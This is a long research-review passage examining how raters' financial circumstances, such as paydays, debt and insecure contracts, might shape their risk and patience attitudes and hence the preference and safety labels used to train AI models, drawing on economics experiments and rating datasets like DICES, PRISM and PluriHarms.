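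An answer that looks risk-averse may therefore be prudent. *A Review of Consequences of Poverty on Economic Decision-Making* points out that guaranteed money can relieve an immediate shortage of cash, so people who are short may choose it however they feel about risk. De Courson and colleagues use the term "risk avoidance" rather than "risk aversion" for a similar reason. In their model, a person's taste for uncertainty is the same on both sides of the threshold, and only the situation changes.

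Patience questions have the same weakness. Even a very patient person would take €100 today over €120 in 90 days if the €100 would prevent a €30 late-payment fee, though the choice looks short-sighted. Falk and colleagues asked people to assume no inflation but did not ask them to assume that they had no bills.

Questions that don't involve money avoid the problem of unequal sums, but rich and poor people may interpret them differently. A wealthy person who reads about "adventure and taking risks" may think of skiing, while a poor person may think of a moneylender or a dangerous commute. Bouchouicha and Vieider checked their question against paid gambles in one district of southern India, where people could choose a 50% chance of 450 rupees. Each step up the six-point survey scale went with a certainty equivalent about 8 rupees higher, less than 4% of the gamble's average payoff. The question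 therefore measures something about financial risk, but only weakly. The check also doesn't show whether rich and poor people understood the question in the same way. To test that, researchers would have to compare the survey answers of richer and poorer people who made the same choices in paid gambles that mattered equally to them.

Whether a rater's caution comes from taste or situation matters for the second of the four steps, from attitudes to labels. A lasting dislike of uncertainty could easily influence a rater's view of somebody else's bakery, but caution that comes from having £20 to spare might not, because the user has £20,000 and the rater's own rent is not at stake. Surveys that mix the two don't show how much of the gap in risk-taking between richer and poorer people would carry over into raters' labels.

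### From correlations to a workforce

Even a perfect measure of attitudes would leave the direction of causation uncertain. Poverty may make people cautious, but cautious people may also turn down the risky jobs and businesses that pay more. Bouchouicha and Vieider note that labour economists tend to emphasise the effect of risk tolerance on income, while development economists emphasise the reverse. Failed gambles alone could put some of the boldest people at the bottom of the income scale. Schooling and health may also influence both income and attitudes.

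The French and British panel helps somewhat because it followed the same people for a year. Lasting differences between people accounted for about half of the variation in their gamble answers. The rest came from people changing their answers from month to month, partly by chance. People also tended to take less risk when their household's income fell relative to its costs. A fixed personality cannot explain that, although an illness or a divorce might cause both changes. Experiments on payday and debt relief come closer to isolating the effect of money.

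The country where raters live is also a poor predictor of their risk attitudes. In the Global Preference Survey, 9% of the variation in risk-taking is between countries and 91% is among people in the same country. Some of that 91% is measurement error, but Falk and colleagues consider it very unlikely that error alone explains why variation is larger within countries than between them. On these figures, knowing a person's country reduces the typical error in guessing their score by less than 5%.

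Raters also differ from the average resident of their country. The labellers whom Casilli described to AFP were mostly under 30, lived in low-wage countries and earned little for their level of education. In the World Values Survey, risk tolerance is higher among younger and more educated people, and among people in poorer countries. Having a low income relative to their neighbours would predict lower risk tolerance, but a labeller who earns a few dollars a day may be poor by British standards and still be close to the middle of the local income distribution. A company that moved its rating work from London to Lagos could therefore end up with more risk-tolerant raters, even though it would pay them less.

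How people become raters adds to the uncertainty. Falk and colleagues found that risk-tolerant people are more likely to be self-employed, and many raters are independent contractors with no promise of future tasks. Some may have accepted those terms because they mind uncertainty less than most people do, and others because they had no better offer. Both groups would have the same contract and hourly rate in a vendor's records.

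## Experiments: what changes in money do to risk-taking and patience

Surveys show that richer and poorer people answer differently, but not that money causes the difference. To test that, researchers need people whose finances differ for a reason unrelated to their character, such as the day a survey happened to reach them. *The Psychology of Poverty* (Haushofer and Salicath, 2023) reviews the studies that do this and finds fairly consistent evidence that people choose less patiently when money is short. The studies' findings on risk contradict one another.

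### How researchers vary money

The cheapest method is priming, which asks people to think about money trouble. In *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, Zhu, You and colleagues (2026) asked 479 adults in two poor regions of rural China to imagine sudden expenses. One group imagined having to find sums such as ¥20,000 within a week, while the other imagined the same events costing about ¥1,000. The larger sum was roughly eight months' income for the average household in the Yunnan sample and nearly two years' in the Shaanxi sample. Imagining the larger sums made people in both regions much more worried. But priming doesn't change anyone's finances, and it may add little to the worries of people who already think about money all day.

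Payday studies use a real change in how much money people have. Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, recruited 3,821 Americans with household incomes below $40,000 and randomly assigned them to get an online survey shortly before or shortly after payday. The group surveyed before payday had a median bank balance about a third lower and had spent 20% to 33% less in the past week. Because everybody knew when they would be paid, a payday study can show the effect of a week with little money, but not the effect of being unsure whether they will be paid again.

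Harvests bring larger changes in money. A farmer who lives off one crop is poor in the weeks before the harvest and relatively well off just after it. Some harvest studies interview the same farmers twice with no comparison group, so practice at the tasks could explain a difference. The harvest also ends farmers' uncertainty about how much they will have to sell, and the effect of that relief is hard to separate from the effect of the money.

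Debt relief can be large and unexpected. In *Reducing Debt Improves Psychological Functioning and Changes Decision Making in the Poor*, Ong, Theseira and Ng (2017) interviewed members of poor households in Singapore before a charity paid off some of their overdue rent, utility and phone bills, and again three months afterward. The average payment was S$2,319, several months' income for many of the households. The study had no control group, and other things changed between the interviews. For example, the share of participants with a job rose from 53% to 60%. Participants had also applied for the relief but did not yet know at the first interview whether they would get it.

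Taking money away from poor people would be unethical, so researchers studying losses create small ones in the laboratory. Haushofer and Fehr (2019), in *Negative Income Shocks Increase Discount Rates*, gave 148 young men in Zurich either 1,000 points or 100 points to start with. The men earned more points by counting zeros in tables for about half an hour. Some of those who had started rich then lost about 919 points, which left them level with men who had been poor throughout. Any difference between these two groups must come from the loss, not the amount they now had. But 919 points were worth only 13 Swiss francs, far less than people lose when they lose a job or a contract.

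### Risk-taking around payday and after debt relief

In the first of two studies, Carvalho and colleagues offered people six gambles on a coin toss. The safest paid $28 whichever way the coin fell, and the riskiest paid $72 or nothing. One participant in ten received the result in cash. People chose much the same gambles before payday as after it. In the second study, which used a different task and new participants, people took slightly more risk before payday, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

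This might mean that a shortage of money has no effect, or that it has two effects that cancel out. As Carvalho and colleagues point out, someone who needs cash has a practical reason to prefer a sure $28, but the experience of being short of money could make the same person more willing to gamble. Their data are consistent with either explanation.

Akesaka, Eibich and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Instability of Risk Preference among the Poor*, did find that risk tolerance changed around payday. Using a long-running survey of older Americans, they compared pensioners interviewed before their Social Security arrived on the third of the month with those interviewed after it. The survey asked people to choose between a job with a safe income for life and one with an equal chance of doubling that income or cutting it, for instance by a third. Among pensioners who relied on Social Security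 for more than half of their household's income, those interviewed before payday were 0.43 standard deviations more risk-tolerant than those interviewed after it. Better-off pensioners showed no such pattern.

That is a big effect for a few days' difference. In the World Values Survey, which asked a different question, people whose incomes were a full standard deviation apart differed by only 0.07 standard deviations in risk tolerance. Rent and mortgage payments in the United States also cluster around the start of the month, which could have affected people's answers. Akesaka and colleagues checked this in Japan, where pensions arrive on the 15th of every second month, and found that older people there also became more willing to take risks just before payday. They kept these conclusions in the version they published in 2023. Still, the gambles were hypothetical, and people with an average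 age of 69 may not take a question about a lifetime job very seriously.

Ong and colleagues, by contrast, found that participants became less risk-averse once the charity had paid their debts, which suggests that debt had been making them cautious. According to Haushofer and Salicath's review, Cassidy found that harvests and income changes had no effect on risk-taking in Pakistan, while Dalton and colleagues found that Vietnamese entrepreneurs took more risk in an investment game after thinking about financial worries.

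| Study | People | Country | What varied | Risk aversion when money was short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carvalho and colleagues, study 1 | 1,056 | United States | Payday | No clear change |
| Carvalho and colleagues, study 2 | 2,600 | United States | Payday | No clear change |
| Cassidy | 530 | Pakistan | Harvest and income | No clear change |
| Akesaka and colleagues | 1,227 | United States | Payday | Lower |
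| Dalton and colleagues | 121 | Vietnam | Priming | Lower |
| Ong and colleagues | 196 | Singapore | Debt relief | Higher |

The review's sample sizes make some of these studies look larger than they were. Carvalho and colleagues could afford to give the risk task to only 45% of their second sample. The pensioners who became bolder before payday were among the roughly 530 people, 43% of their sample, who depended on Social Security.

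The size of the change in money does not explain the pattern. Debt relief, the largest change, made people take more risk, but the pensioners also took more risk, not slightly less, when they were short of money. The Vietnamese entrepreneurs also took more risk, although their finances had not changed at all. The desperation threshold allows for both directions because it predicts caution just above the threshold and gambling below it. Testing that explanation requires knowing how close each person was to being unable to pay for essentials, which the review's summary does not include.

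The effect of money worries may also depend on the type of risk. Zhu and colleagues gave people a set of money gambles and a set of vaccines in which a larger health benefit came with a higher chance of side effects. Imagining a large expense had no significant effect on choices among the money gambles in either region. In Yunnan, however, it raised the share of people who chose the safest vaccine from 64.6% to 82.1%. In Shaanxi, the poorer region, it had no significant effect on that choice. Only one of the four comparisons showed a clear effect, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If it holds up, a rater with money worries could be warier than usual when judging medical advice but judge financial advice as usual.

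### Feeling poorer than other people

Fehr and Reichlin (2021), in *Status, Control Beliefs, and Risk-Taking*, used a survey question to make some people feel poor without taking any money from them. They asked a representative sample of Germans which of five brackets their wealth fell into. For half of them the lowest bracket ran up to €275,000, and for the other half the highest bracket began at €112,000, so someone with €120,000 would be in the lowest bracket on one list and the highest on the other. Everyone then chose between gambles for real money.

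People who saw the list that made them look poor took more risk. Their risk aversion, which economists often summarise in a single number, was about 0.5 (19%) lower. On the usual formula, that would raise the sure amount that the average person values as much as an even chance of €100 or €200 from about €129 to about €132. Fehr and Reichlin also cite an earlier experiment in which people on low incomes bought more lottery tickets after being prompted to think of themselves as relatively poor.

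The effect came mainly from people who believed that luck or fate decides how their lives turn out, while those who felt in control did not respond. A rater whose projects close without explanation has good reason to feel little control, but the survey measured a fairly stable belief that people already held, so it does not show that insecure work would create that belief. The result suggests that pay relative to others could matter separately from the amount of pay. A specialist on $50 an hour who learns that colleagues earn $300 might react more like the people who saw the first list than a $15 rater who knows only other $15 raters would.

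Recessions and natural disasters mostly have the opposite effect. Haushofer and Salicath report that studies have generally found people more risk-averse after these events, though they note one conflicting result. Such events do much more than reduce income. A flood may kill neighbours, and people who live through a recession learn that a bad outcome they had thought unlikely can happen. Both experiences may make people more cautious even if their own finances don't change. Because these events affect a whole region at once, they could also shift the average risk attitude of raters who live there.

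### Patience

The results for patience are more consistent. In the payday study, Carvalho and colleagues asked people to divide $500 between an earlier and a later payment, with interest on the later one. The earlier payment would go out either that day or four weeks later, depending on the question. When it was immediate rather than four weeks away, people surveyed before payday shifted $10.60 more towards it than people surveyed after payday did. The difference is statistically clear but small, about 2% of the $500.

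This is a difference in present bias, the extra weight that people give to what they can have now. A present-biased person might choose £100 today over £110 next month, yet choose £110 in seven months over £100 in six, although the extra wait is a month in both cases. Carvalho and colleagues found no sign that people before payday cared less about the future in general, because those people responded to higher interest just as much as people after payday did.

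In Zurich, Haushofer and Fehr offered the men 30 francs in six or twelve months, or a smaller sum the next day. Those who had lost points would accept about 16.40 francs the next day, while those who had been poor all along wanted about 19.40. Having few points throughout had no significant effect on patience. If these results carry over to ordinary life, a sudden loss of income makes people more impatient than a low but steady income does. However, the results are fragile, because the main test of present bias was only just significant (p = 0.048) and the sample included no women.

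Haushofer and Salicath list nine comparisons of patience, and mark eight of them as showing more impatience or present bias. They include debt relief in Singapore, the harvest in Pakistan and a payday study by Dykstra, in which 1,229 Americans chose once between a smaller early payment and a larger late one. The count is less one-sided than it looks, because two of the eight come from West and colleagues, who found that people became less patient after receiving money. West and colleagues suggest that the windfall made people unsure about their future finances. A freelance rater who has a good month but can't predict the next one is in a similar position.

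*Why do the poor sometimes behave in unusual ways?*, a second review, by Khodadoust, Malek al-Sadati and colleagues, covers 26 experiments published between 2012 and 2024. Over 90% of the results on patience showed more discounting under scarcity. On risk, 60% of studies reported less risk-taking, 20% reported more and 20% found no link. The risk results lean further towards caution than those in Haushofer and Salicath's table, partly because this review included only studies that also examined the mental processes involved. The risk percentages are round enough that they could come from as few as five studies.

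### A loan at 30% a month

A loan, like the late-payment fee in the earlier example, can make a patient person look impatient. Suppose someone owes £100 to a lender who charges 30% a month, and a researcher offers them £100 today or £120 next month. If they take the £100, they can repay the loan in full. If they wait for the £120, they will owe £130 by then and be £10 short. They are better off taking the money today, even if they value next month's pounds as much as today's.

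Suppose payday comes and they clear the loan. The researcher makes the same offer, and this time they wait, because waiting earns them £20. Only their debts have changed, but a researcher who ignored the loan would conclude that this person valued next month's pound at 83 pence or less before payday, and that being paid had made them more patient. Under what economists call the liquidity explanation, people who are short of cash, and can borrow only at high rates or not at all, get more use out of money now than later.

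Carvalho and colleagues found some support for it. The extra present bias before payday was significant among people without a credit card, who would have found it harder to borrow, but half as large and not significant among people with one. However, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Choices about work are a better test of patience than choices about money, because people can't use spare time to pay off a loan. Carvalho and colleagues let people choose between a short survey due within five days and a 30-minute survey due within 35 days. People tended to choose the longer, later survey, but those choosing before payday did so no more often than those choosing after it. This suggests that the shortage of cash before payday changed how much people valued having money that week, but not how patient they were.

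Khodadoust and colleagues and *Financial scarcity and financial avoidance* both cite an experiment by Hilbert and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. People discounted the future more steeply when they were actually short of money in the experiment or expected to be, but not when they merely felt short.

Other results are harder to explain by liquidity. Bartoš and colleagues asked 289 Ugandans to divide work and entertainment between earlier and later dates, and found them less patient after a reminder of their money worries. The reminder didn't change their finances, and they weren't choosing between sums of money. In Zurich, the men who had lost points had exactly as much as the men they were compared with. In Singapore, Ong and colleagues found that present bias fell more when the charity cleared more debts, but had no clear relation to the amount it paid. If people had only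 needed cash, the amount should have mattered more. The researchers think that each creditor takes up attention, with letters to answer and threats to fend off. Clearing a whole debt may also have had a practical benefit, such as ending the risk of having the electricity cut off.

Researchers also disagree about whether people connect an experimenter's £100 to their own debts. If, as some economists argue, participants consider such offers in isolation, the borrower would compare £100 with £120 and never think of the 30% loan. Haushofer and Salicath conclude that scarcity clearly increases discounting, but that it is uncertain how much of the increase is psychological.

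### Scarcity theory and its replications

The best-known psychological account is *Scarcity* (2013), by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir. They define scarcity as "having less than you feel you need" and argue that it changes how people think. Someone with an unpaid bill keeps thinking about it, which leaves less attention and self-control for everything else. Mullainathan and Shafir call this mental capacity "bandwidth". They also argue that people "tunnel", concentrating on the pressing problem and neglecting less urgent matters that may be as important. Later researchers took the theory to predict that scarcity makes people less patient and more risk-averse.

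In an early experiment, Mani and colleagues asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to think about difficult financial problems, and reported that those with low incomes then did worse on tests of reasoning and self-control. Indian sugarcane farmers did worse on similar tests before the harvest than after it. In laboratory games by Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, players with small budgets of time or points borrowed too much from later rounds.

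Later work has given much weaker support for the effects of scarcity. Haushofer and Salicath list 20 experiments on mental performance. Nine found that scarcity made it worse, two found that scarcity improved it, and the others found no effect or mixed effects. In 2021, O'Donnell and colleagues reported repeating 20 scarcity experiments, a count they later corrected to 19. Only four produced a statistically significant result the second time, and none of those four measured mental performance.

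Shah and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of the repeated experiments had not studied scarcity in the sense they meant. They added that the audit ran online, with some tasks adapted to fit, while many of the original studies were done in person. These are fair points, and a different audit might have confirmed more of the findings. But an effect that disappears when people do a task on a screen at home would be a poor basis for predictions about raters, who mostly work that way. Haushofer and Salicath offer another possibility, that games and imagined bills are too weak to reproduce the effects of real poverty.

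Studies of real changes in people's money disagree about whether they affect mental performance. Neither of the American payday studies found any change. Lichand and Mani found that income shocks in Brazil impaired performance when they were a surprise, but not when people expected them. That would help explain the American results, since paydays are expected, and it suggests that an abrupt project closure is more likely than a low wage to impair raters. Kaur and colleagues varied when Indian factory workers had cash in hand, and the workers made fewer mistakes on days when they had more. Raters who are preoccupied with a bill may likewise misread answers or miss errors, which would make their labels less reliable without necessarily biasing them towards or against warnings.

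The link from lost bandwidth to attitudes is weaker still. In *Financial scarcity and financial avoidance*, players of a household budgeting game put off more bills when they were short of money. Tunnelling predicts that their attention would shift too, but eye-tracking showed no change in what they looked at. *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* (Huang and Zhu, 2026) surveyed 468 rural residents in China. People who felt shorter of money described themselves as worse at planning, and worse planners were less oriented towards the future, as the theory predicts. But worse planners were also less risk-averse, the opposite of the prediction. The survey measured planning with two questions, and because it took place at one point in time, it cannot show what caused what.

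### Stress

Stress could link money to risk-taking even without a loss of mental bandwidth. Haushofer and Fehr (2014) proposed that poverty causes stress, and that stress makes people short-sighted and risk-averse, which helps keep them poor. Haushofer and Salicath were much more doubtful in a later review. In one experiment, a drug that raises levels of the stress hormone cortisol made men take more risk, but not women. In another, people took more risk with possible gains while experimenters caused pain in their forearms. In a third, people who had just held a hand in ice-cold water took less risk with gains and more with losses.

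Timing may account for part of this. A gamble can look attractive to someone in a painful situation because it offers a way out, while someone who has just escaped such a situation may avoid risk for fear of ending up in another. A rater in a financial crisis and one who has recently come through a crisis might therefore have opposite attitudes to risk. However, all of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, and money trouble can last for years. Researchers cannot ethically put people under years of financial stress, so the laboratory results may be a poor guide to its effects.

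### From paydays to preference labels

If a shortage of money changes raters' labels, the experiments give more reason to expect impatience than caution. The two would sometimes lead to the same label, since an impatient rater, like a cautious one, might prefer the warning about the bakery. But an impatient rater might also prefer an answer that tells a user to take a holiday now and save for a pension later, which is not cautious advice. Researchers who tested only questions about investments could confuse impatience with caution.

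If raters are impatient only because they lack cash, or cautious only because they have little to spare, this may not affect their labels at all. Impatience that comes from worry or mental overload seems more likely to carry over into their judgments about other people. What raters would pass on therefore depends largely on how much of the effect is psychological, which is uncertain.

Nobody can yet predict which way a change in money would shift raters' attitudes to risk. Before payday, a rater might be bolder, like the American pensioners, or no different, like the participants in the larger payday study. A rater with heavy debts might be more cautious, as people in Singapore were before the charity helped them. A company that raised its raters' pay could not assume that their labels would favour either more risk or less. Haushofer and Salicath's tables also leave out large cash-transfer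 programmes, and most of the changes they cover were brief or one-off, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a lasting rise in income.

Even a real payday effect could leave a model unchanged. If a vendor collects labels evenly through the month, its data will always include the same mix of weeks when raters are short of money and weeks when they are comfortable, so the swings will largely average out. They would matter more if an AI company ordered a rush batch in the last week of the month, when every rater paid monthly was short of money. Abrupt closures and pay cuts don't follow this cycle, and are more like the surprise losses studied in Zurich and Brazil than like a payday. But those two studies measured patience and mental performance, not whether people who suddenly lose income become warier of risk.

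## Rating studies: who judges an answer harmful, and on whose behalf

To find out whether raters' finances affect their labels, researchers need ratings linked to facts about the people who gave them. Several such datasets exist, mostly for studying why people disagree about offensive or dangerous content. Few record anything about money, and in those that do, income on its own has not predicted how harmful people find a text. But people who rate for a living can lose work when a reviewer disagrees with them, and none of these datasets reproduces that pressure.

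### Hardship and the sense of danger

The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, asks people how worried they are that everyday hazards such as traffic accidents and severe weather could seriously harm them. The foundation's *What the world worries about* (2024) draws on nearly 147,000 interviews. According to its *The Quiet Hazards* (2026), at least half of the world's people now worry about each everyday risk on the list, for the first time since the poll began in 2019.

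The poll also suggests how poverty could affect judgments of harm. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2024) reported that in 2021, workers who found it "very difficult" to get by on their income were more likely than better-off workers to have been harmed by hazards at work. People who have experienced a danger often take it more seriously. Leeds University Business School's *Feeling threatened, feeling ready and being ready* (2026), which combines the poll with the team's own studies, found that people with bad experiences of the weather saw more risk in it, consistently across countries.

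Work may be an exception. In 2021 it was the only hazard where people who had suffered harm in the previous two years outnumbered those who were very worried. The foundation suggests that workers may underestimate the danger or not think the consequences very severe. A rater who used to work on building sites might therefore find advice about working without a harness either more or less alarming than an office worker would.

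Moral judgments may also differ by class. In studies that Côté, Piff and Willer published in 2013, people of higher social class were more willing to harm one person to benefit several others, apparently because they felt less empathy for the person harmed. A richer rater might likewise tolerate an answer that helps most users and hurts a few. But the bakery question doesn't involve a trade-off between people, because the same user stands to gain or lose.

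### Which datasets ask about money

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the best-known sets of safety ratings. The rated conversations are ones in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In the more detailed of the dataset's two parts, 123 Americans each rated all 350 conversations on 16 questions, such as whether the last reply contained misinformation or could lead to serious harm. The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, which left 104 ratings of each conversation, compared with three to five in most datasets.

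The DICES dataset records raters' gender, ethnicity and age, but not their income. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a further analysis of these ratings, found that the three traits affected raters' judgments in combination with one another and with the content of the conversation. Income could partly explain some of those differences, but DICES can't be used to check this.

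Preference datasets have the same gap. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) surveyed 1,500 people, 1,396 of whom went on to talk to chatbots and score the answers from 1 to 100. The survey recorded employment status (7.5% were unemployed and looking for work) but not income. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up with 530 of the same people, also reports employment status. The 2024 paper compares its participants with the raters in five earlier studies of RLHF and language models by age, gender, ethnicity and education, but not by income or employment. Aya, a multilingual collection of example questions and answers from volunteers, records its contributors' age, gender and languages, but not their income.

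A few datasets include some information about raters' economic circumstances. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) includes raters' self-reported income. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked people in 21 countries to judge their own socio-economic status, and released the ratings as D3CODE. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalyses D3CODE and three other sets of ratings of online comments, one of which includes income.

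| Dataset | What people rated | Raters | Information about money or work | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Chatbot conversations | 104 | None | Aroyo and colleagues |
| PRISM | Chatbot answers | 1,396 | Employment status | *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* |
| PluriHarms | Requests to a chatbot | 100 | Income | Li and colleagues |
| D3CODE | Online comments | 4,309 | Self-rated socio-economic status | Davani and colleagues |
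| Measuring Hate Speech | Social media comments | 1,385 | Income | Maurer and colleagues |
| POPQUORN | Reddit comments | 262 | Occupation | Maurer and colleagues |
| CTDP | Social media comments | 10,958 | None | Maurer and colleagues |

The counts in the last three rows are of raters who remained after Maurer and colleagues had cleaned the data.

None of the descriptions mentions savings, debts or whether raters can count on next month's work, so researchers cannot use the datasets to identify people who are well paid but insecure. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *2025 Poll Questions* (2025) already includes a question researchers could use, which asks people to suppose their household suddenly lost all its income.

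### How much a rater's background explains

PluriHarms is the most direct test of income. Li and colleagues used an AI model to write requests ranging from harmless to clearly dangerous, and selected 150, most of them borderline. Each rater imagined a chatbot giving a helpful and accurate reply, then scored the potential harm from 0 to 100. Features of the request, such as whether it involved self-harm or crime, explained about 27% of the variation in scores. The raters' characteristics, including their psychology, explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of those characteristics.

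Income did not significantly predict how much harm raters saw, but education did, with more educated raters seeing less. Raters with more education also tended to have higher incomes, and the analysis kept only the predictors that improved it, so education may have been a proxy for income.

An effect that explains 2.3% of the variation can also be larger than it sounds. Suppose half of the raters score everything nine points higher than the other half, and scores have a standard deviation of 30 points. The difference between the halves would explain only a little over 2% of the variation, because most of it comes from the requests and from individual quirks. But a company that switched from using only one half to using only the other would shift its average score by nine points. The small percentage therefore rules out an enormous effect of income, but income could still shift the average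 enough to matter.

In D3CODE, differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in how offensive raters found comments, compared with 2.9% for country and 0.7% for region. Any effect of personal finances would be part of that 39.5%, along with temperament, values and habits in using the scale. The differences between regions remained after Davani and colleagues controlled for socio-economic status. Moral values were more informative. On five-point scales, a rater who scored one point above their country's average on concern for protecting others from harm rated comments 0.14 points more offensive.

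Maurer and colleagues applied a stricter test, which allowed for some people's tendency to score everything high. An analysis that ignores this can mistake one person's habit for a trait of their whole group. In this test, no single fact about raters predicted the scores in Measuring Hate Speech or POPQUORN. Fifteen effects remained in Measuring Hate Speech, most of them related to the wording of the comments, and none involved income. In D3CODE, socio-economic status predicted scores only in combination with other factors, such as living in Egypt or China. The method pushes small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it could have missed a weak effect of income. Li and colleagues' test of raters' traits did not allow for personal scoring habits, so its finding about education may be less reliable than it looks.

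Findings in the wider literature are similar. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, household income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the differences between raters. But most of this work concerns insults and dangerous requests. Someone who is strict about slurs may not be strict about business loans, and no known dataset records people of known income choosing between a cautious and a bold answer about a user's savings.

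### When inconsistency looks like leniency

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not reflect settled preferences. One person in PRISM scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help in pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, and 0 to a reworded request for much the same thing.

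They then compared how much each PluriHarms rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy or child harm, with how much random selections of that person's scores varied. A ratio of 1 between the two means that the rater's scores were no more alike within themes than across them. The less consistent half of the raters seemed more tolerant of harm, scoring requests 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half.

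Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests, but simulations in their appendix suggest a smaller effect. With panels of five, drawing only on the consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests, and drawing only on the inconsistent half changed it on 11. These add up to 28 requests, or 18.7%, so the reported figure seems to combine both changes. Removing inconsistent raters seems to account for only about 11%.

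Filtering by this measure might also remove some careful raters along with the careless ones. The requests within a theme could range from mild to dangerous, and a rater who told them apart would have more varied scores than one who gave 90 to anything that mentioned children.

A researcher could easily mistake raters' inconsistency for a sign that poverty makes people more tolerant of harm. Suppose low-paid raters are more often tired or rushed, so that 70% of them fall into the less consistent half, compared with 30% of high-paid raters. With a gap of 13.2 points between the halves, the low-paid raters would score requests about 5 points lower on average, even if income had no influence on their views.

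Careless choices between two answers cause a similar problem. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a careless label as a coin toss. If 80% of careful raters prefer the warning about the bakery, and a tired group labels a fifth of its pairs by coin toss, only 74% of that group's labels will favour the warning, so the group would seem bolder than it is. On pairs where most careful raters prefer the bold answer, the same carelessness would make the group seem more cautious. A real taste for risk should push labels towards the bold answer on both kinds of pair, so researchers can tell it from carelessness by comparing them.

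Income did not predict inconsistency in PluriHarms, so this confusion probably did not distort its results. But all of its raters did the same task, which took about an hour and paid $15 an hour, so the study cannot show what happens when poorer raters also have shorter deadlines and worse contracts.

The sample was also small for studying income. The published test result for the 13.2-point gap implies that raters' personal averages had a standard deviation of roughly 14 points. If Li and colleagues had compared the richer 50 raters with the poorer 50, chance alone could have produced a five-point gap, so a real effect of that size would have been hard to detect.

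### Somebody else's savings

There are good reasons to expect raters' finances to matter little. The experiments on paydays and debts asked people about their own money, whereas the £20,000 in the bakery question belongs to somebody else. Raters also have written guidelines that describe a good answer. And a rater who would never start a business can still recognise sound advice about starting one.

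Polman and Wu's 2020 meta-analysis gives this argument some support. They found that people take slightly more risk on average when choosing for somebody else than for themselves. Raters who are wary with their own money might therefore be less wary with a user's.

That average does not settle whether raters' finances matter, because everyone could be a little bolder when choosing for others while the most cautious people still gave the most cautious advice. Raters' finances would be irrelevant only if people's attitudes to their own risks did not predict what they choose for others, and a comparison of averages cannot show that.

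Ratings of AI-generated images offer a closer parallel. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, asked 637 people how harmful they found each image and how harmful other people would find it. When people answered for themselves, a Black rater had a 57% chance of giving a higher score than a white rater, and a woman had a 55% chance of giving a higher score than a man, where 50% would mean no difference. When they answered for others, the figures fell to 53% and 52%, which reduced each gap by more than half.

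If answering for others also narrows the gaps between richer and poorer raters, studies that ask for personal reactions will overstate the effect of money on labels. The parallel is imperfect because the bakery rater has to decide what is good for the user, not guess how the user would feel. People also gave higher harm scores when they answered for others, so thinking about strangers could make raters both more alike and more cautious.

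Raters can also express an attitude to risk only if the two answers differ in riskiness. If both bakery answers recommend a market stall, the label will depend on style or accuracy. Such pairs may be common. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) tested 21 language models on everyday questions and found that their answers all suited the same 41% of people's preferences. Common training methods then struggled to learn what other people wanted, because the answers were too similar. Data like that would show little sign of raters' caution.

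### What written guidelines change

Raters in the public datasets had more freedom than most commercial raters. Li and colleagues told people to use their own values, and the PRISM researchers deliberately gave no guidelines for scoring. Companies that want consistent labels give much more detailed instructions, which should leave less room for raters' personal circumstances to affect their judgments.

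Davani and colleagues gave half of their participants a definition of "extremely offensive language" and left the others to rely on their own idea of it. The statistic that compares differences between regions with other variation was about a fifth lower with the definition (15.22 rather than 18.95), but raters from different regions still disagreed significantly. The definition was one sentence and described only the top of the scale, so fuller guidelines might reduce disagreement more.

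Detailed questions do not guarantee agreement either. The DICES raters answered 16 specific questions about each conversation, yet their majority verdict conflicted with an in-house safety expert's on 34% of the conversations. The expert judged the conversation unsafe and the raters judged it safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. Such experts write the guidelines that other raters follow, so they know what the company wants to count as unsafe.

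This complicates any comparison of low-paid and high-paid raters. A company that replaced crowdworkers with its own safety experts would probably get stricter labels, while the education result in PluriHarms suggests that hiring people with more degrees would produce more lenient ones. The raters' own finances need not cause either difference. To isolate the effect of money, researchers would need raters with similar schooling and the same training in the guidelines.

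Guidelines also don't cover every case. Given an instruction to warn users about serious financial risks, raters must still decide whether £20,000 is serious for this user and how long the warning can be before it becomes a lecture. Their own circumstances are most likely to matter in these decisions.

### When pay depends on agreement

Raters don't bear the user's losses, but their own income may depend on the label they choose. Suppose a rater thinks the encouraging answer is better, but expects that a reviewer would choose the warning seven times out of ten. The honest label then has only a 30% chance of matching the reviewer's. If raters can lose a bonus or a place on the project over mismatches, choosing the warning makes sense even for a rater who would willingly take the financial risk of opening a bakery.

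Financially insecure raters have more reason to avoid unusual choices. A few rejections matter little to a lawyer who rates answers in the evenings, but they matter a lot to someone who pays the rent from rating. A fixed cut-off would increase the difference. If a vendor dropped everyone whose agreement with reviewers fell below 80%, a rater at 95% could risk some unusual choices, but a rater at 81% would have to avoid them. The cut-off resembles the desperation threshold, except that the rater needs to maintain an agreement score rather than cover the rent.

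Liu and colleagues analyse how companies could check and reward raters. Companies commonly compare a rater's labels with an expert's, but this works poorly for preferences because a conscientious rater may disagree with the expert. Liu and colleagues propose checking raters for self-consistency instead. That should also give raters less reason to guess what a reviewer wants, although someone who always picked the answer with a warning would look consistent.

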